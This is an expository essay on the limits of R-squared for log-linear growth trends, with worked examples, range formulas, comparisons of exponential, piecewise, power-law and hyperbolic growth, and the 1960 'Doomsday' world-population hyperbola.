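# Why a high R-squared on a log-linear fit says little about predictive validity

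## What R-squared on a log axis measures, and what a forecast needs

A log-linear fit is a straight line through the logarithms of a quantity plotted against time. Analysts usually fit the line by least squares, which minimizes the sum of squared vertical distances to the points. They use such lines to describe and extend exponential growth in, for example, the number of transistors on a chip, the cost of an insurance claim or the computing power used for an AI model. They usually report R-squared (the coefficient of determination) with the fit. It runs from 0 to 1 and is often 0.95 or higher for these fits.

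People often argue that if the points on a log axis lie close to a line, with an R-squared of about 0.98, then extending the line a few years should give a sound forecast. METR's trend in the length of tasks that AI models can complete is a much-discussed recent case, but the argument is older. *A Statistical Note on Trend Factors* (Barclay, 1991) describes an insurance bureau that had used R-squared to measure how much credibility to give a trend.

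### From exponential growth to a straight line

Exponential growth follows y = A·e^(rt), where A is the starting value, r the growth rate and t the time. Taking base-10 logarithms of both sides gives

log₁₀ y = a + b·t

which is the equation of a straight line. As Cook, in *Trying to fit exponential data*, points out, this turns an awkward curve-fitting problem into ordinary linear regression. The slope b counts orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year. The doubling time is log₁₀ 2 divided by b, or about 0.301/b. A slope of 0.1 therefore means a doubling roughly every three years, and a slope of 0.5 a doubling every 0.6 years, or 7.2 months.

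### R-squared by hand

The definition is

R² = 1 − (residual sum of squares) / (total sum of squares)

A residual is the gap between a point and the fitted line. The total sum of squares uses the gaps between the points and their average. For example, the base-10 logarithms of five invented yearly values, 10, 20, 100, 200 and 1,000, average 1.920. The least-squares line through these logarithms starts at 0.920 and rises by exactly 0.5 a year.

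| Year | Value | log₁₀ | Line | Residual | Residual squared | Squared gap from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1.000 | 0.920 | +0.080 | 0.0063 | 0.8472 |
| 1 | 20 | 1.301 | 1.420 | −0.119 | 0.0143 | 0.3836 |
| 2 | 100 | 2.000 | 1.920 | +0.080 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 |
| 3 | 200 | 2.301 | 2.420 | −0.119 | 0.0143 | 0.1449 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 3.000 | 2.920 | +0.080 | 0.0063 | 1.1655 |
| Sum | | | | | 0.0475 | 2.5475 |

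So R² = 1 − 0.0475/2.5475 = 0.981.

The denominator of R-squared is the squared error from predicting the same value, the average logarithm, for every year. Here that prediction is 83. R-squared therefore compares the sloping line with a flat one, which is an implausible model for a quantity that has just grown a hundredfold.

R-squared depends on the total sum of squares as well as the residuals, so it can rise sharply while the residuals stay the same. In one example, Barclay drew ten yearly values at random around 50 and fitted a line, with an R-squared of 0.024. Barclay then added 0 to the first value, 1 to the second, 2 to the third and so on. Every residual stayed the same, but R-squared rose to 0.952. *The Usefulness of the R2 Statistic* (Fonticella, 1998) analyzes this example and reports a residual sum of squares of 4.460 for both fits, while the total sum of squares rises from 4.571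 to 93.121. Fonticella thought it unlikely that the second line would forecast any better than the first, and concluded that R-squared measures how clearly the slope differs from zero.

### Four things it is not

A forecast needs a small error, but R-squared has no units, so you can't work out from it how far a forecast will miss. Armstrong (2001), in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, cites interest-rate models by Elliott and Baier that fitted past data with R-squared values as high as 0.996. Their forecasts one month ahead were less accurate than assuming no change. Armstrong also retells a story of Milton Friedman's from 1945. Friedman had regressed the time to failure of turbine-blade alloys on stress, temperature and composition. R-squared was high and the other statistics looked good. He used the model to recommend two new alloys that it predicted would last several hundred hours, but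 each ruptured in under four hours in the laboratory. Neither model was a log-linear trend, but the same inference, from a high R-squared to accurate forecasts, failed in both cases.

A forecast needs the correct functional form, which a high R-squared does not guarantee. Barclay also fitted an exponential to ten years of values from a noiseless curve whose growth was slowing, 25 times the square root of the years since 1977. R-squared was 0.946 even though the exponential was the wrong shape. Two years past the data, the fitted curve was at 107.0 and the true one at 90.1, an overshoot of 18.7%. The misfit was visible in the residuals, which ran negative, then positive, then negative again, where a sound fit would have left them in no particular order. *General Prediction Theory and the Role of R2* (Christensen, 2007) fits a straight line to measurements of atmospheric pressure against the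 boiling point of water. The R-squared is 0.992, yet a plot of the residuals shows an obvious curve. *F-Tests, R2, and Other Distractions* (Shalizi, 2015) makes the general point that R-squared can be arbitrarily close to 1 when the true relationship is not a line.

A forecast needs a precisely known slope, and the five points above don't provide one, despite their R-squared of 0.981. The standard 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from 0.37 to 0.63, which puts the doubling time between 5.8 and 9.7 months. Five years after the last point, the line reaches about 263,000, with a 95% prediction interval from 27,000 to 2.6 million. As Cook notes, uncertainty that widens steadily on the log axis widens exponentially on the original one. More than five points would narrow the interval, but the calculation also assumes that growth is exponential and that each year's deviation is independent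 of the last, and the second assumption often fails for data collected over time.

A regression on time can find a trend in a random walk, a series in which each value is the previous one plus a random step, even when the series has none. In *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, Nelson and Kang (1983) regressed trendless random walks on time. They got R-squared values around 0.44 regardless of the length of the series, and the conventional tests were strongly biased towards finding a trend. This is a reason to doubt the error bars on a fitted growth rate. It is no reason to doubt that a quantity which has grown a thousandfold has grown, because 0.44 is far below an R-squared of 0.98.

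A high R-squared does not establish a causal law, though the phrase "variance explained" suggests that it does. Shalizi points out that regressing X on Y gives the same R-squared as regressing Y on X, so the number can hardly show that one explains the other. *Evaluating the regression model*, a chapter of OTexts' online forecasting textbook, reports a regression of Australian air passengers on rice production in Guinea with an R-squared of 0.958, because both happened to rise. The chapter adds that such regressions may give reasonable short-term forecasts but will generally not keep working. In a trend line, the explanatory variable is the date, which causes nothing. In an earlier essay, *Of Variance Explained; or, Chronicles of Deaths Smoothed* (2012), Shalizi proposed the more modest term "variance retained", meaning the share of the variation that remains when a smooth line replaces the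 data.

### The log scale and the original scale

R-squared calculated on the logarithms differs from R-squared calculated on the quantity itself, and either can be high while the other is not. In the five-point example, converting the fitted line back into values (8.3, 26, 83, 263 and 833) and comparing them with the data gives an R-squared of 0.954, compared with 0.981 on the logarithms.

The change in how errors are weighted matters more than the drop. On the log axis, equal ratios count equally, so a 20% error at 10 counts as much as a 20% error at 1,000. The first and last years each contribute 13% of the residual sum of squares on that axis, while on the original scale the last year alone contributes 87%. If the first value had been 5 instead of 10 and the line had stayed the same, the residual sum of squares would have nearly doubled on the log axis but risen by less than 0.1% on the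 original scale.

The right scale depends on the purpose. Someone planning a power supply cares about absolute amounts, while someone checking whether a doubling time has held cares about ratios. But R-squared values can't be compared across the two scales. Christensen fitted the boiling-point data in two better ways, and got 0.9984 with a quadratic in temperature and 0.9980 with a line through the logarithm of pressure. Those values are "not comparable" because they describe different variables. After converting the log fit back to pressure, Christensen got 0.9983, and the two models predicted almost equally well. *Transformations and R^2* (Scott and Wild, 1991) reports a real example of two models that were the same for practical purposes but had very different R-squared values on their transformed scales.

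Taking logarithms usually raises R-squared, according to the University of Virginia Library's *Is R-squared Useless?*, but in a simulation in the article, the log version met the assumptions of regression better and had a slightly lower R-squared (0.054 against 0.061). Software does not always make the choice of scale obvious. Milliman's *Arius Deterministic Exhibit Statistics* describes an actuarial program that calculates R-squared for an exponential curve from the logarithms, and warns that a high value may not be a reliable indicator of the trend.

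### In-sample fit and out-of-sample error

Everything so far concerns in-sample fit, which is how closely a curve matches the data it was fitted to. A forecast has to be judged by its out-of-sample error, the gap between the forecast and data not used in the fitting. A method's predictive validity is how well its forecasts match later outcomes at a stated distance ahead. A method may have high predictive validity one year ahead and none ten years ahead.

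A decomposition in Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, helps to locate the trouble. The expected squared error of a prediction is the sum of three parts:

expected squared error = noise + bias² + estimation variance

Noise is the scatter that would remain even if the analyst knew the true curve. Bias comes from fitting the wrong kind of curve, and estimation variance comes from fitting it to a limited sample. A high R-squared on a log axis shows that, at the dates in the data, noise and bias together were small relative to the total spread. Bias at a future date depends on what the true curve does then. Estimation variance grows with distance from the middle of the data, which is why the interval in the five-point example was so wide.

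Statisticians disagree about how harshly to judge R-squared. Shalizi has "never found a situation where it helped at all". Christensen defends it as an internal measure of predictive ability, meaning one based on the same data as the fit. This defence assumes that the observations are a random sample from a population and that the predictions are for other members of that population. It may well be right in such cases, but a forecast concerns dates later than any in the sample, and a random draw from the past can't include those dates.

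In-sample R-squared tends to overstate how well a model predicts, even for new members of the same population. *Designing for Prediction* (2026) derives formulas in which the expected out-of-sample R-squared is in general no higher than the population's in-sample value, with a gap that depends on the size and arrangement of the sample. *The out-of-sample R^2* (2023) notes that the out-of-sample value can range from 1 down to minus infinity, and is negative when the model predicts worse than a simple baseline such as the average.

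Armstrong would not use R-squared for time-series forecasts even on fresh data, because the version that squares the correlation between forecast and outcome overlooks bias. On a log axis, a forecast that is four times too low at every date runs parallel to the truth, so its squared correlation is 1 even though its factor error, the ratio between forecast and outcome, is four throughout. Armstrong grants that fit is of some help, since a model that cannot account for any of the past is unlikely to be useful for the future. For choosing between methods, Armstrong recommends hindcasting, which means withholding the most recent data and scoring forecasts against it.

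### Four shapes of growth

Bias is the part of the error that matters most when extrapolating far beyond the data, and it depends on which curve the quantity follows. Four candidates are common.

Exponential growth, y = A·e^(rt), has a constant growth rate, so it plots as a straight line on a log axis for as long as it lasts.

Piecewise exponential growth has one constant rate up to a breakpoint and another after it. With rates r₁ and r₂ and a breakpoint at time c, y = A·e^(r₁t) until c and y = A·e^(r₁c + r₂(t − c)) afterward. On a log axis, this is two straight segments that meet in a kink at c.

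In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises over time. The simplest form is y = C/(s − t), where C sets the scale and s is a fixed date. The growth rate is 1/(s − t), so it doubles each time the remaining time halves, and y goes to infinity as t approaches s. On a log axis, the curve bends upwards. No physical quantity can become infinite, so anyone who fits this curve expects the quantity to stop following it before s.

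A logistic curve, y = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − m))), levels off at a ceiling K. Long before the date m, it is almost indistinguishable from an exponential with rate r. At m, the inflection point, it reaches half its ceiling and stops accelerating. On a log axis, it flattens towards a horizontal line as it approaches K.

### The argument in steps

The case against reading a high R-squared as a sign of a good forecast can now be set out as premises and a conclusion.

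1. R-squared on a log axis compares the fitted line with a flat one. For a given residual scatter, the more orders of magnitude the data climb, the closer it comes to 1.
2. Over the span of many real data sets, exponential, piecewise, hyperbolic and early logistic growth all lie close enough to a straight line on a log axis to score highly. This premise is a matter of degree, and it weakens when the series is long and the scatter small.
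3. Past the last data point the four curves separate, and the ratio between their forecasts widens with distance.
4. A high R-squared is therefore to be expected whichever of the four the quantity is following, and it gives little reason to prefer one forecast to another.
5. Forecast error, on data that the fit did not use, does depend on which curve is right. It is the only one of these measures that tests the forecast itself.

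## Why a wide range of values pushes R-squared toward one

A quantity that grows exponentially, with some random scatter around its trend, appears on a base-10 log axis as a rising line plus noise. R-squared is the share of the total variance that comes from the line. The noise contributes s², where s is the residual scatter in log units. The line's contribution depends on how far it climbs. If the dates are evenly spaced and the line climbs D orders of magnitude between the first and the last, its heights fill an interval of length D evenly, and numbers that fill an interval evenly have a variance of the squared length divided by 12. This gives

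R² ≈ (D²/12) / (D²/12 + s²)

The approximation is slightly low for short series, because the exact variance of the line over n dates is D²/12 multiplied by (n + 1)/(n − 1). In the five-point example of the previous section, where the line climbs two orders of magnitude, the variance is 0.5 for the line and 0.0095 for the noise, so R-squared is 0.981, as before.

The table shows the formula's results for three levels of scatter. Scatter of a factor of two means a typical point lies at about double or half the trend value.

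| Orders of magnitude climbed (D) | Scatter of a factor of 1.26 (s = 0.1) | Scatter of a factor of 2 (s = 0.3) | Scatter of a factor of 4 (s = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 0.997 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| 8 | 0.998 | 0.98 | 0.94 |

The scatter around the line is the same in every row of the middle column, so the increase in R-squared from 0.48 to 0.98 comes entirely from the wider range of values.

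Only the ratio of D to s matters, so anyone who knows R-squared and the total climb can work back to the scatter:

s ≈ D·√((1 − R²) / (12R²))

At an R-squared of 0.98, the scatter around the trend (s) is about 4% of the range the data span (D), with both measured in orders of magnitude. That means scatter of about 10% when the data span one order of magnitude, about 33% when they span three, and a factor of 2.1 when they span eight. Two charts can therefore have the same R-squared even though one quantity usually stays within 10% of its trend and the other is typically off by a factor of more than two.

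Cornell and Berger (1987), in *Factors that Influence the Value of the Coefficient of Determination*, give the same formula for straight-line regression in general and credit it to a 1981 article by Ranney and Thigpen. They constructed three data sets with the same residual variance and the same range of the explanatory variable, but with slopes of 0.8, 2.0 and 3.2. R-squared was 0.67, 0.93 and 0.97, respectively. For a growth trend, the climb D is the slope multiplied by the length of the record, so with the same residual variance, a slow-growing quantity needs a longer record than a fast-growing one to reach a high R-squared.

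Narrowing the range of values lowers R-squared. In *The coefficient of determination exposed!*, a 1973 article for chemists, Hahn generated 110 points along a line with a slope of 1 and scatter of 1, for values of X from 10 to 20. R-squared was 0.89. When Hahn kept only the 30 points with X between 14 and 16, it fell to 0.21. (The formula above predicts 0.89 and 0.25.) Christopher Achen gave political scientists a similar demonstration in 1977, publishing two scatter plots with the same fit around the line but R-squared values of 0.2 and 0.5. King (1986) retells it in *How Not to Lie with Statistics*. His mock advice to anyone who just wants a big R-squared includes adding or deleting observations to increase the variance of the explanatory variable, as starting the record earlier does in a trend chart.

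Shalizi concludes that R-squared values can't be compared across data sets, since the same model can have very different values on different data. A quantity that has grown a millionfold and is fitted with an R-squared of 0.98 isn't necessarily more predictable than one that has grown tenfold and is fitted with an R-squared of 0.90. By the formula, the data scatter around the first fit by a factor of about 1.8 and around the second by a factor of about 1.25.

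The spacing of the dates also affects R-squared. If half the points sit at each end of the record, the variance of the line is D²/4, three times as much as with even spacing. With scatter of a factor of two, a climb of two orders of magnitude then gives an R-squared of 0.92 instead of 0.79. Cornell and Berger warn that a cluster of 5 to 20 observations may have an R-squared below 0.2, and that adding one observation far outside the cluster could raise it above 0.95. A collection of recent machines plus one from decades earlier has this layout, and its R-squared depends largely on the early machine.

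### Forecast intervals depend on scatter

The textbook error bar for a forecast contains no R-squared at all. If a log-linear trend continues, the variance of the forecast error at date t is

s²·(1 + 1/n + (t − t̄)²/Sxx)

Here n is the number of points, t̄ is their average date, Sxx is the sum of the squared distances of the dates from t̄, and s² is the residual sum of squares divided by n − 2. The 1 in the brackets accounts for the scatter of the new point, 1/n for uncertainty about the height of the line, and the last term for uncertainty about its slope. A 95% prediction interval extends about twice the square root of this variance on either side of the line, or somewhat more when there are few points.

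A log-linear trend is fitted to 21 yearly points that scatter around it by a factor of two. Five years after the last point, the 95% prediction interval extends 0.73 orders of magnitude either way, so the outcome should fall between about a fifth of the forecast and five times the forecast. The interval is equally wide whether the quantity rose by one order of magnitude over the 20 years of data, with an R-squared near 0.5, or by eight, with an R-squared above 0.98.

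A wide range does help in predicting when a quantity will reach a given level, because the same error in level corresponds to less time on a steep trend than on a shallow one. An error of 0.73 orders of magnitude corresponds to less than two years of growth in the series that climbed eight orders, but more than 14 years in the series that climbed only one. A high R-squared is therefore a good sign for predictions of timing, if the line continues.

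The formula assumes that condition holds and has no term for a growth rate that changes after the last data point, so the interval is best read as a minimum estimate of the uncertainty. It is still far more useful to a forecaster than R-squared. Hahn preferred the standard error of estimate, s, as a single measure of predictive ability because it enters directly into these intervals. King likewise calls R-squared a poor substitute for using the intervals directly. Hahn also lists extrapolation beyond the range of the data, which is the purpose of a trend forecast, among the hazards of regression.

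### Series that only rise

The formula assumes that growth is exponential. Many series that never fall, though not all, have a high R-squared on a log axis even when their growth is not exponential.

Suppose a quantity stays constant, jumps once, and stays constant again. If the jump comes at a fraction c of the way through the record, a straight line fitted to the logarithms has

R² = 3c(1 − c)

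Suppose the record runs from time 0 to 1 and the logarithm jumps by h at time c. The dates have a variance of 1/12, the logarithms have a variance of h²c(1 − c), and their covariance is hc(1 − c)/2. R-squared is the squared covariance divided by the product of the variances, which simplifies to 3c(1 − c). Because h cancels, a doubling and a millionfold jump at the same time give the same R-squared. If the jump comes midway through the record, R-squared is 0.75, which is high for a series with no growth before or after the jump. It is 0.56 if the jump comes a quarter of the way through, and 0.14 if it comes 5% of the way through.

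A series whose growth is packed into one end of the record gets a low R-squared, which is the exception to the rule that rising series get a high one. A quantity that stayed constant for 95 years and then jumped once would also get 0.14, however large the jump. A high R-squared therefore does show that the growth was spread over the record.

Growth need not be smooth to produce a high R-squared. If the logarithm rises in k equal jumps at even intervals and stays flat in between, R-squared is 1 − 1/(k + 1)². Two jumps give 0.89, three give 0.94 and nine give 0.99. A technology that advanced in three sudden jumps would look like steady exponential progress to anyone who saw only the R-squared.

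Even random upward jumps produce an R-squared close to one. Suppose the logarithm rises at each date by an independent random amount drawn from an exponential distribution, which produces many small steps and a few large ones. With 12 steps, the largest accounts for about a quarter of the total rise on average. R-squared still averages about 0.94 for 12 steps and about 0.975 for 30, because large and small steps tend to even out over the series.

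Forecasting this series is much harder than you would expect from those numbers. Suppose the average step is a doubling, and an analyst fits a line to 12 steps and extends it for another 12. The standard formula gives a typical forecast error of about 0.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of three. The actual typical error is about 1.6 orders of magnitude, a factor of nearly 40. The formula assumes that deviations from the line are independent, but here every unusually large or small step shifts all later values.

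Econometricians call such a series a random walk with drift. Ventosa-Santaulària (2009) surveys the processes that produce spurious regression, in which least squares seems to find a relationship that isn't there. They include random walks with and without drift, and trends with breaks. Most early work on the problem relied on simulation, until Phillips and Durlauf (1988), in *Trends versus Random Walks in Time Series Analysis*, worked out the large-sample behavior of the usual estimates and tests when an analyst wrongly includes a time trend in the model.

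The residuals can mislead too. In Barclay's example, a wave in the residuals showed that the fitted curve was wrong. But Nelson and Kang report in *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression* that random walks also have wave-like residuals after a fitted trend is removed, and that these waves are purely an artifact of the procedure. A wave is a sign that something is wrong with the model of a line plus independent noise, but it isn't enough to tell whether the trend is curved or random steps are accumulating.

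### Range drowns noise but not curvature

In the range formula, R-squared approaches one as D grows because the underlying trend is straight. If the trend bends on the log axis, the limit is lower.

The R-squared of a fitted line is the squared correlation between the logarithms and the dates. A correlation, as UC San Diego's *Bivariate linear relationships* explains, stays the same when one of the variables is multiplied by a positive constant. Stretching the log axis, so that the same shape climbs six orders of magnitude instead of two, is a multiplication of this kind. A noise-free curve therefore keeps its R-squared however far it climbs. If that value is q, and V is the variance of the curve's heights, then adding noise gives roughly

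R² ≈ q·V / (V + s²)

A wide range pushes V/(V + s²) toward one and leaves q where it was.

For instance, if the logarithm rises with the square of the elapsed time, q is 0.94, and at the last date the curve is above the fitted line by a sixth of its total rise. If the data span two orders of magnitude, that gap is a factor of 2.2, and if they span six, it is a factor of ten. R-squared is 0.94 in both cases, although the fitted line in the second case is much further from the most recent value, which is where a forecast has to start.

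A wide range of values also makes curvature easier to detect. As the range widens, the gaps between a curved trend and the fitted line grow while the noise stays the same size, so a bend that would be invisible over one order of magnitude can be obvious over eight. Cornell and Berger advise researchers who are unsure whether a relationship is straight to widen the range for this reason, and to take some observations near the middle. They also describe a test that compares the spread among repeated measurements at the same value of X, which can only be noise, with the remaining distance from the line. If that distance is much too large for noise to explain, the line is the wrong shape. Historical trends rarely include true repeats, but a plot of the residuals against time serves a similar purpose.

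R-squared can't distinguish noise from curvature, because it counts both as residual variation. The best-known illustration is a set of four small data sets that the statistician Francis Anscombe constructed in 1973 to argue for the use of graphs. According to Rodríguez's *The Anscombe Datasets*, all four have 11 observations, the same averages, the same fitted line, the same residual sum of squares and an R-squared of 0.67. One is an ordinary noisy line and another is a smooth curve with hardly any noise. In a third, all but one of the points lie on a line different from the fitted one, and in the last a single distant point determines the slope. A forecaster who saw the four graphs would extend them in different ways.

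R-squared is more useful for comparing two models of the same logarithms on the same dates, although it still measures only in-sample fit. The range of values is then the same for both models, so any difference in R-squared comes from the residuals alone. A rise from 0.98 to 0.99 means that the second model has half the residual variance of the first. Shalizi accepts this use but remarks that one might as well compare the mean squared errors directly.

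### Charts of record-setting systems

Many charts of technological progress show only the systems that set a record when they appeared, such as the fastest computer of its day. The points on such a chart always rise, even if the underlying data have no trend, because the chart leaves out every system that failed to beat the previous best.

The first eight digits of pi (3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2 and 6) show how strong this effect can be. A line fitted to their logarithms has an R-squared of 0.20. The record-setting digits are 3, 4, 5 and 9, in positions 1, 3, 5 and 6, and a line fitted to only their logarithms has an R-squared of 0.87. That line also predicts values above 9 for later positions, which no digit can reach.

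Four points are very few, but a longer series of records can arise in much the same way. Suppose the number of attempts at a task grows exponentially, while their quality never improves on average but varies widely, with a long tail of outstanding results. If the logarithm of quality follows an exponential distribution, new records arrive at a constant average rate, and each one raises the logarithm of the record by an independent random amount. The records then follow a roughly straight line on a log axis, with an R-squared of roughly 0.9 for a dozen steps. The best result does improve, but the trend would slow if growth in the number of attempts slowed, and neither the chart nor its R-squared shows this.

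Plotting records is reasonable when the question concerns the best available system. However, the residual scatter of a series of records measures how unevenly the records advanced and leaves out the spread among ordinary systems, so a prediction interval built from it applies to the next record, not to the next product. Averaging has a similar but milder effect. In an example by Cornell and Berger, a line through 15 measurements, three at each of five values of X, has an R-squared of 0.90. A data set with only the average at each value gives the same line and an R-squared of 0.93.

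### What a high R-squared does establish

Defenders of R-squared can point out that a high value still rules out a lot. King, an otherwise harsh critic of the statistic, grants that a high R-squared often comes with small standard errors and narrow confidence intervals, and is therefore "generally good news". In *'Truth' Is Stranger Than Prediction, More Questionable Than Causal Inference*, King (1991) accepted that Robert Luskin's partial defense of R-squared had appropriately qualified several of the earlier criticisms.

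A high R-squared rules out a flat history if there are enough points. Hahn tabulates the R-squared values that unrelated variables would reach by chance only one time in 20, assuming independent and normally distributed errors. The threshold is 0.77 for five points, 0.40 for ten and 0.04 for a hundred. Log-linear fits with ten or more points and an R-squared of 0.95 are well above this threshold. For three points, however, the threshold is 0.994, and chance produces 0.976 or more one time in ten, so a trend through three systems proves very little at any R-squared people usually report.

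A test can strongly reject a flat line even when the true relationship isn't a straight line. Shalizi simulated 200 points from a curve that first falls and then rises, with noise that grows along with it, and tested a sloping line against a flat one. The largest p-value in 10,000 repetitions was around 10⁻³⁵. Shalizi concludes that it would be crazy to prefer the flat line, but that this doesn't answer whether a straight line is the right model.

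A high R-squared also rules out a history that strayed far from its trend relative to the total climb. At an R-squared of 0.95, the typical departure from the line is about 7% of the climb, and at 0.98 it is about 4%. A quantity that repeatedly lost half its gains on the log axis and then regained them could not have an R-squared that high. Departures can still be large in absolute terms when the climb is long, since 4% of eight orders of magnitude is about a factor of two.

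Most usefully for a forecaster, it means that the slope is large compared with its standard error. For a least-squares line the ratio of the standard error to the slope is

√((1 − R²) / (R²·(n − 2)))

For 21 points, the formula gives a standard error of 3% at an R-squared of 0.98 and 24% at 0.48. If the deviations from the line are independent, the first analyst knows the average growth rate and doubling time quite precisely. The random-step series shows how much that precision depends on the deviations being independent. With 12 steps and an R-squared of 0.94, the formula gives a standard error of 8%, and the fitted slope is typically within about 10% of the actual growth rate from the first point to the last. But as an estimate of the average step the process will keep producing, the slope has a standard error of about 31%.

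R-squared is therefore better evidence about the average growth rate over the record than about the rate at its end. When the logarithm of a quantity rises with the square of time, the fitted line has an R-squared of 0.94 and matches the average growth rate exactly, but by the last date the quantity is growing twice as fast as the line implies.

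## Why exponential, piecewise and hyperbolic growth score alike

When the logarithm of a quantity rises with the square of time, a straight line fits the logarithm well in sample but badly afterward. The same is true of other common growth curves. The calculations below leave out noise, so any shortfall from an R-squared of 1 comes from the shape of the curve.

### A growth rate that changes once

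Suppose a quantity grows at rate a for the first half of a record and at rate b for the second half. Measure time from the middle, so that the record runs from −1 to 1. The logarithm is then a·t before the middle and b·t after it, which is the same as

m·t + d·|t|, where m = (a + b)/2 and d = (b − a)/2

The distance from the middle, |t|, is symmetrical, so it has no correlation with t. The least-squares line therefore has slope m, the average of the two rates, and the d·|t| term adds only a constant to it. If the dates are evenly spread, t has a variance of 1/3 and |t| has a variance of 1/12. This gives

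R² = (m²/3) / (m²/3 + d²/12) = 4(a + b)² / (4(a + b)² + (b − a)²)

If the growth rate doubles halfway through the period, a log-linear fit has an R-squared of 36/37, or 0.973. If the rate triples, the R-squared is 0.94, and if it rises tenfold, 0.86. Even a quantity that doesn't grow at all in the first half and starts growing in the second gets 0.80. Swapping the two rates doesn't change the R-squared, so a value of 0.973 is equally consistent with a growth rate that doubled and one that halved.

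Suppose a quantity's doubling time falls from 7 months to 3.5 months halfway through a six-year record. The quantity doubles about 5.1 times in the first three years and 10.3 times in the next three, for a total rise of about 44,000-fold. A log-linear fit to the whole record has an R-squared of 0.97 and a doubling time of 4.7 months, although the quantity never grew at that rate. At the end of the record, the actual value is 2.4 times the fitted value. If the faster growth continues, the actual value will be 4.4 times the fitted value after one more year and eight times after two.

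With one point per quarter, the textbook 95% prediction interval two years ahead extends to a factor of 3.8 on either side of the line, and the outcome is still well outside it. The formula assumes that the misfit is random scatter, which would be as likely to put the next point below the line as above it.

A later change in the growth rate lowers R-squared less but makes the forecast worse. If the doubling time falls from 7 to 3.5 months only in the last of the six years, R-squared is 0.991, higher than with the earlier change, because most of the record still follows the old rate. The fitted line therefore stays close to that rate, and two years after the record ends its forecast is about 20 times too low.

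### Power laws and hyperbolas

In power-law growth, a quantity is proportional to a fixed power of the time since some starting date. Its growth rate falls steadily, because each doubling requires the elapsed time to increase by the same factor. When we take the logarithm of the quantity, the power only multiplies the logarithm of elapsed time, so it doesn't affect R-squared. Linear, quadratic and cubic growth all get the same R-squared over the same period. That value is 0.93 when the last observation is ten times as far from the starting date as the first observation.

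A hyperbola can get exactly the same R-squared as a power law. If y = C/(s − t), the logarithm of y depends on the logarithm of the time remaining until s, just as in a power law it depends on the logarithm of elapsed time. Reversing the time axis turns one into the other, so a hyperbola followed for nine tenths of the time until s also gets 0.93, though its growth is speeding up while the power law's is slowing down.

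The table compares four quantities that all start at 10 and reach 100 after 90 years. For each, it also shows an extrapolation of the line fitted to the logarithms.

| Growth over the 90 years | R-squared | Year 99: line | Year 99: actual | Year 180: line | Year 180: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1.00 | 126 | 126 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Growth rate doubles in year 45 | 0.97 | 104 | 136 | 825 | 2,150 |
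| Linear, one unit a year | 0.93 | 154 | 109 | 900 | 190 |
| Hyperbola, infinite in year 100 | 0.93 | 68 | 1,000 | 399 | no value |

The R-squared values are within 0.07 of each other, but nine years past the data, the largest outcome is nine times the smallest. The linear series and the hyperbola have identical R-squared values, yet the fitted line is too high by a factor of 1.4 for the linear series and too low by a factor of about 15 for the hyperbola.

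A hyperbola is even harder to recognize early. If it becomes infinite in year 100, the quantity has only doubled by year 50. A log-linear fit to those 50 years has an R-squared of 0.992 and is 5% too low at the last date. The actual value is 1.5 times the fitted value by year 75 and 5.7 times by year 95. The early part of a logistic curve, covered in a later section, also belongs to this group.

Noise can make an exponential series score lower than a linear one. The range formula in the previous section gives an R-squared of 0.89 for an exponential series that grows tenfold with scatter of a factor of 1.26. The noise-free linear series gets 0.93.

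### A date for infinite population

World population supplied a real test of an extrapolated hyperbola, and its deadline passed on 13 November 2026. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. All three worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois. Standard population models assumed that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might have a higher growth rate. They let the rate increase with a power of the population N, which leads to

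N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

where t₀ is the date at which N becomes infinite. Least squares gave k = 0.990, almost exactly the simple hyperbola, and t₀ = 2026.87, with an error of 5.5 years either way. Under this formula the population doubles in about half the time remaining until t₀. (The paper prints a factor of 0.445, but its own general equation gives 0.50.)

The date 2026.87 falls on 13 November, von Foerster's birthday. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen calls the exact day a joke and points to the 5.5-year error in the fine print of von Foerster's paper.

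The fitted curve rose about 28-fold over the record, with a root-mean-square deviation of about 7%. That corresponds to an R-squared of roughly 0.99 on a log axis. Korotayev and Markov, in *Mathematical Modeling of Biological and Social Phases of Big History*, later compared the hyperbola with more detailed estimates for 1000 to 1970 and got an R-squared of 0.996. They seem to have calculated it on population in millions rather than on the logarithm, so the large recent values count most.

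An ordinary log-linear fit would have been much worse. A straight line fitted on a log axis to yearly values from the 1960 curve has an R-squared of 0.87 and is 3.5 times too low by 1958. Because the record was long and the scatter small, R-squared could show that population growth had not been exponential.

Von Foerster and colleagues trusted the extrapolation partly because it extended the record by only 4% of its length. But their fitted curve doubles about five times between the first estimate and 1958, then six more times before the last year of the forecast, so the extrapolation is longer than the record when measured in doublings.

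They also calculated how well earlier rulers could have predicted the date with the population evidence of their day. Charlemagne would have been accurate to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They could score these apparent hindcasts only against a date from their own fit, since 2026 was still 66 years away. Estimates that converge on one date show that the data kept following the same curve, but not that the curve will continue to that date.

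### When population left the curve

The forecast did well for about three decades. Umpleby, in *Papers on World Population*, lists two follow-ups in *Science*: James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and Umpleby's own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). The historian Alan MacEachern, in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), writes that population began to fall behind the formula around 1993. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, writes that population was still ahead of the formula in 1994.

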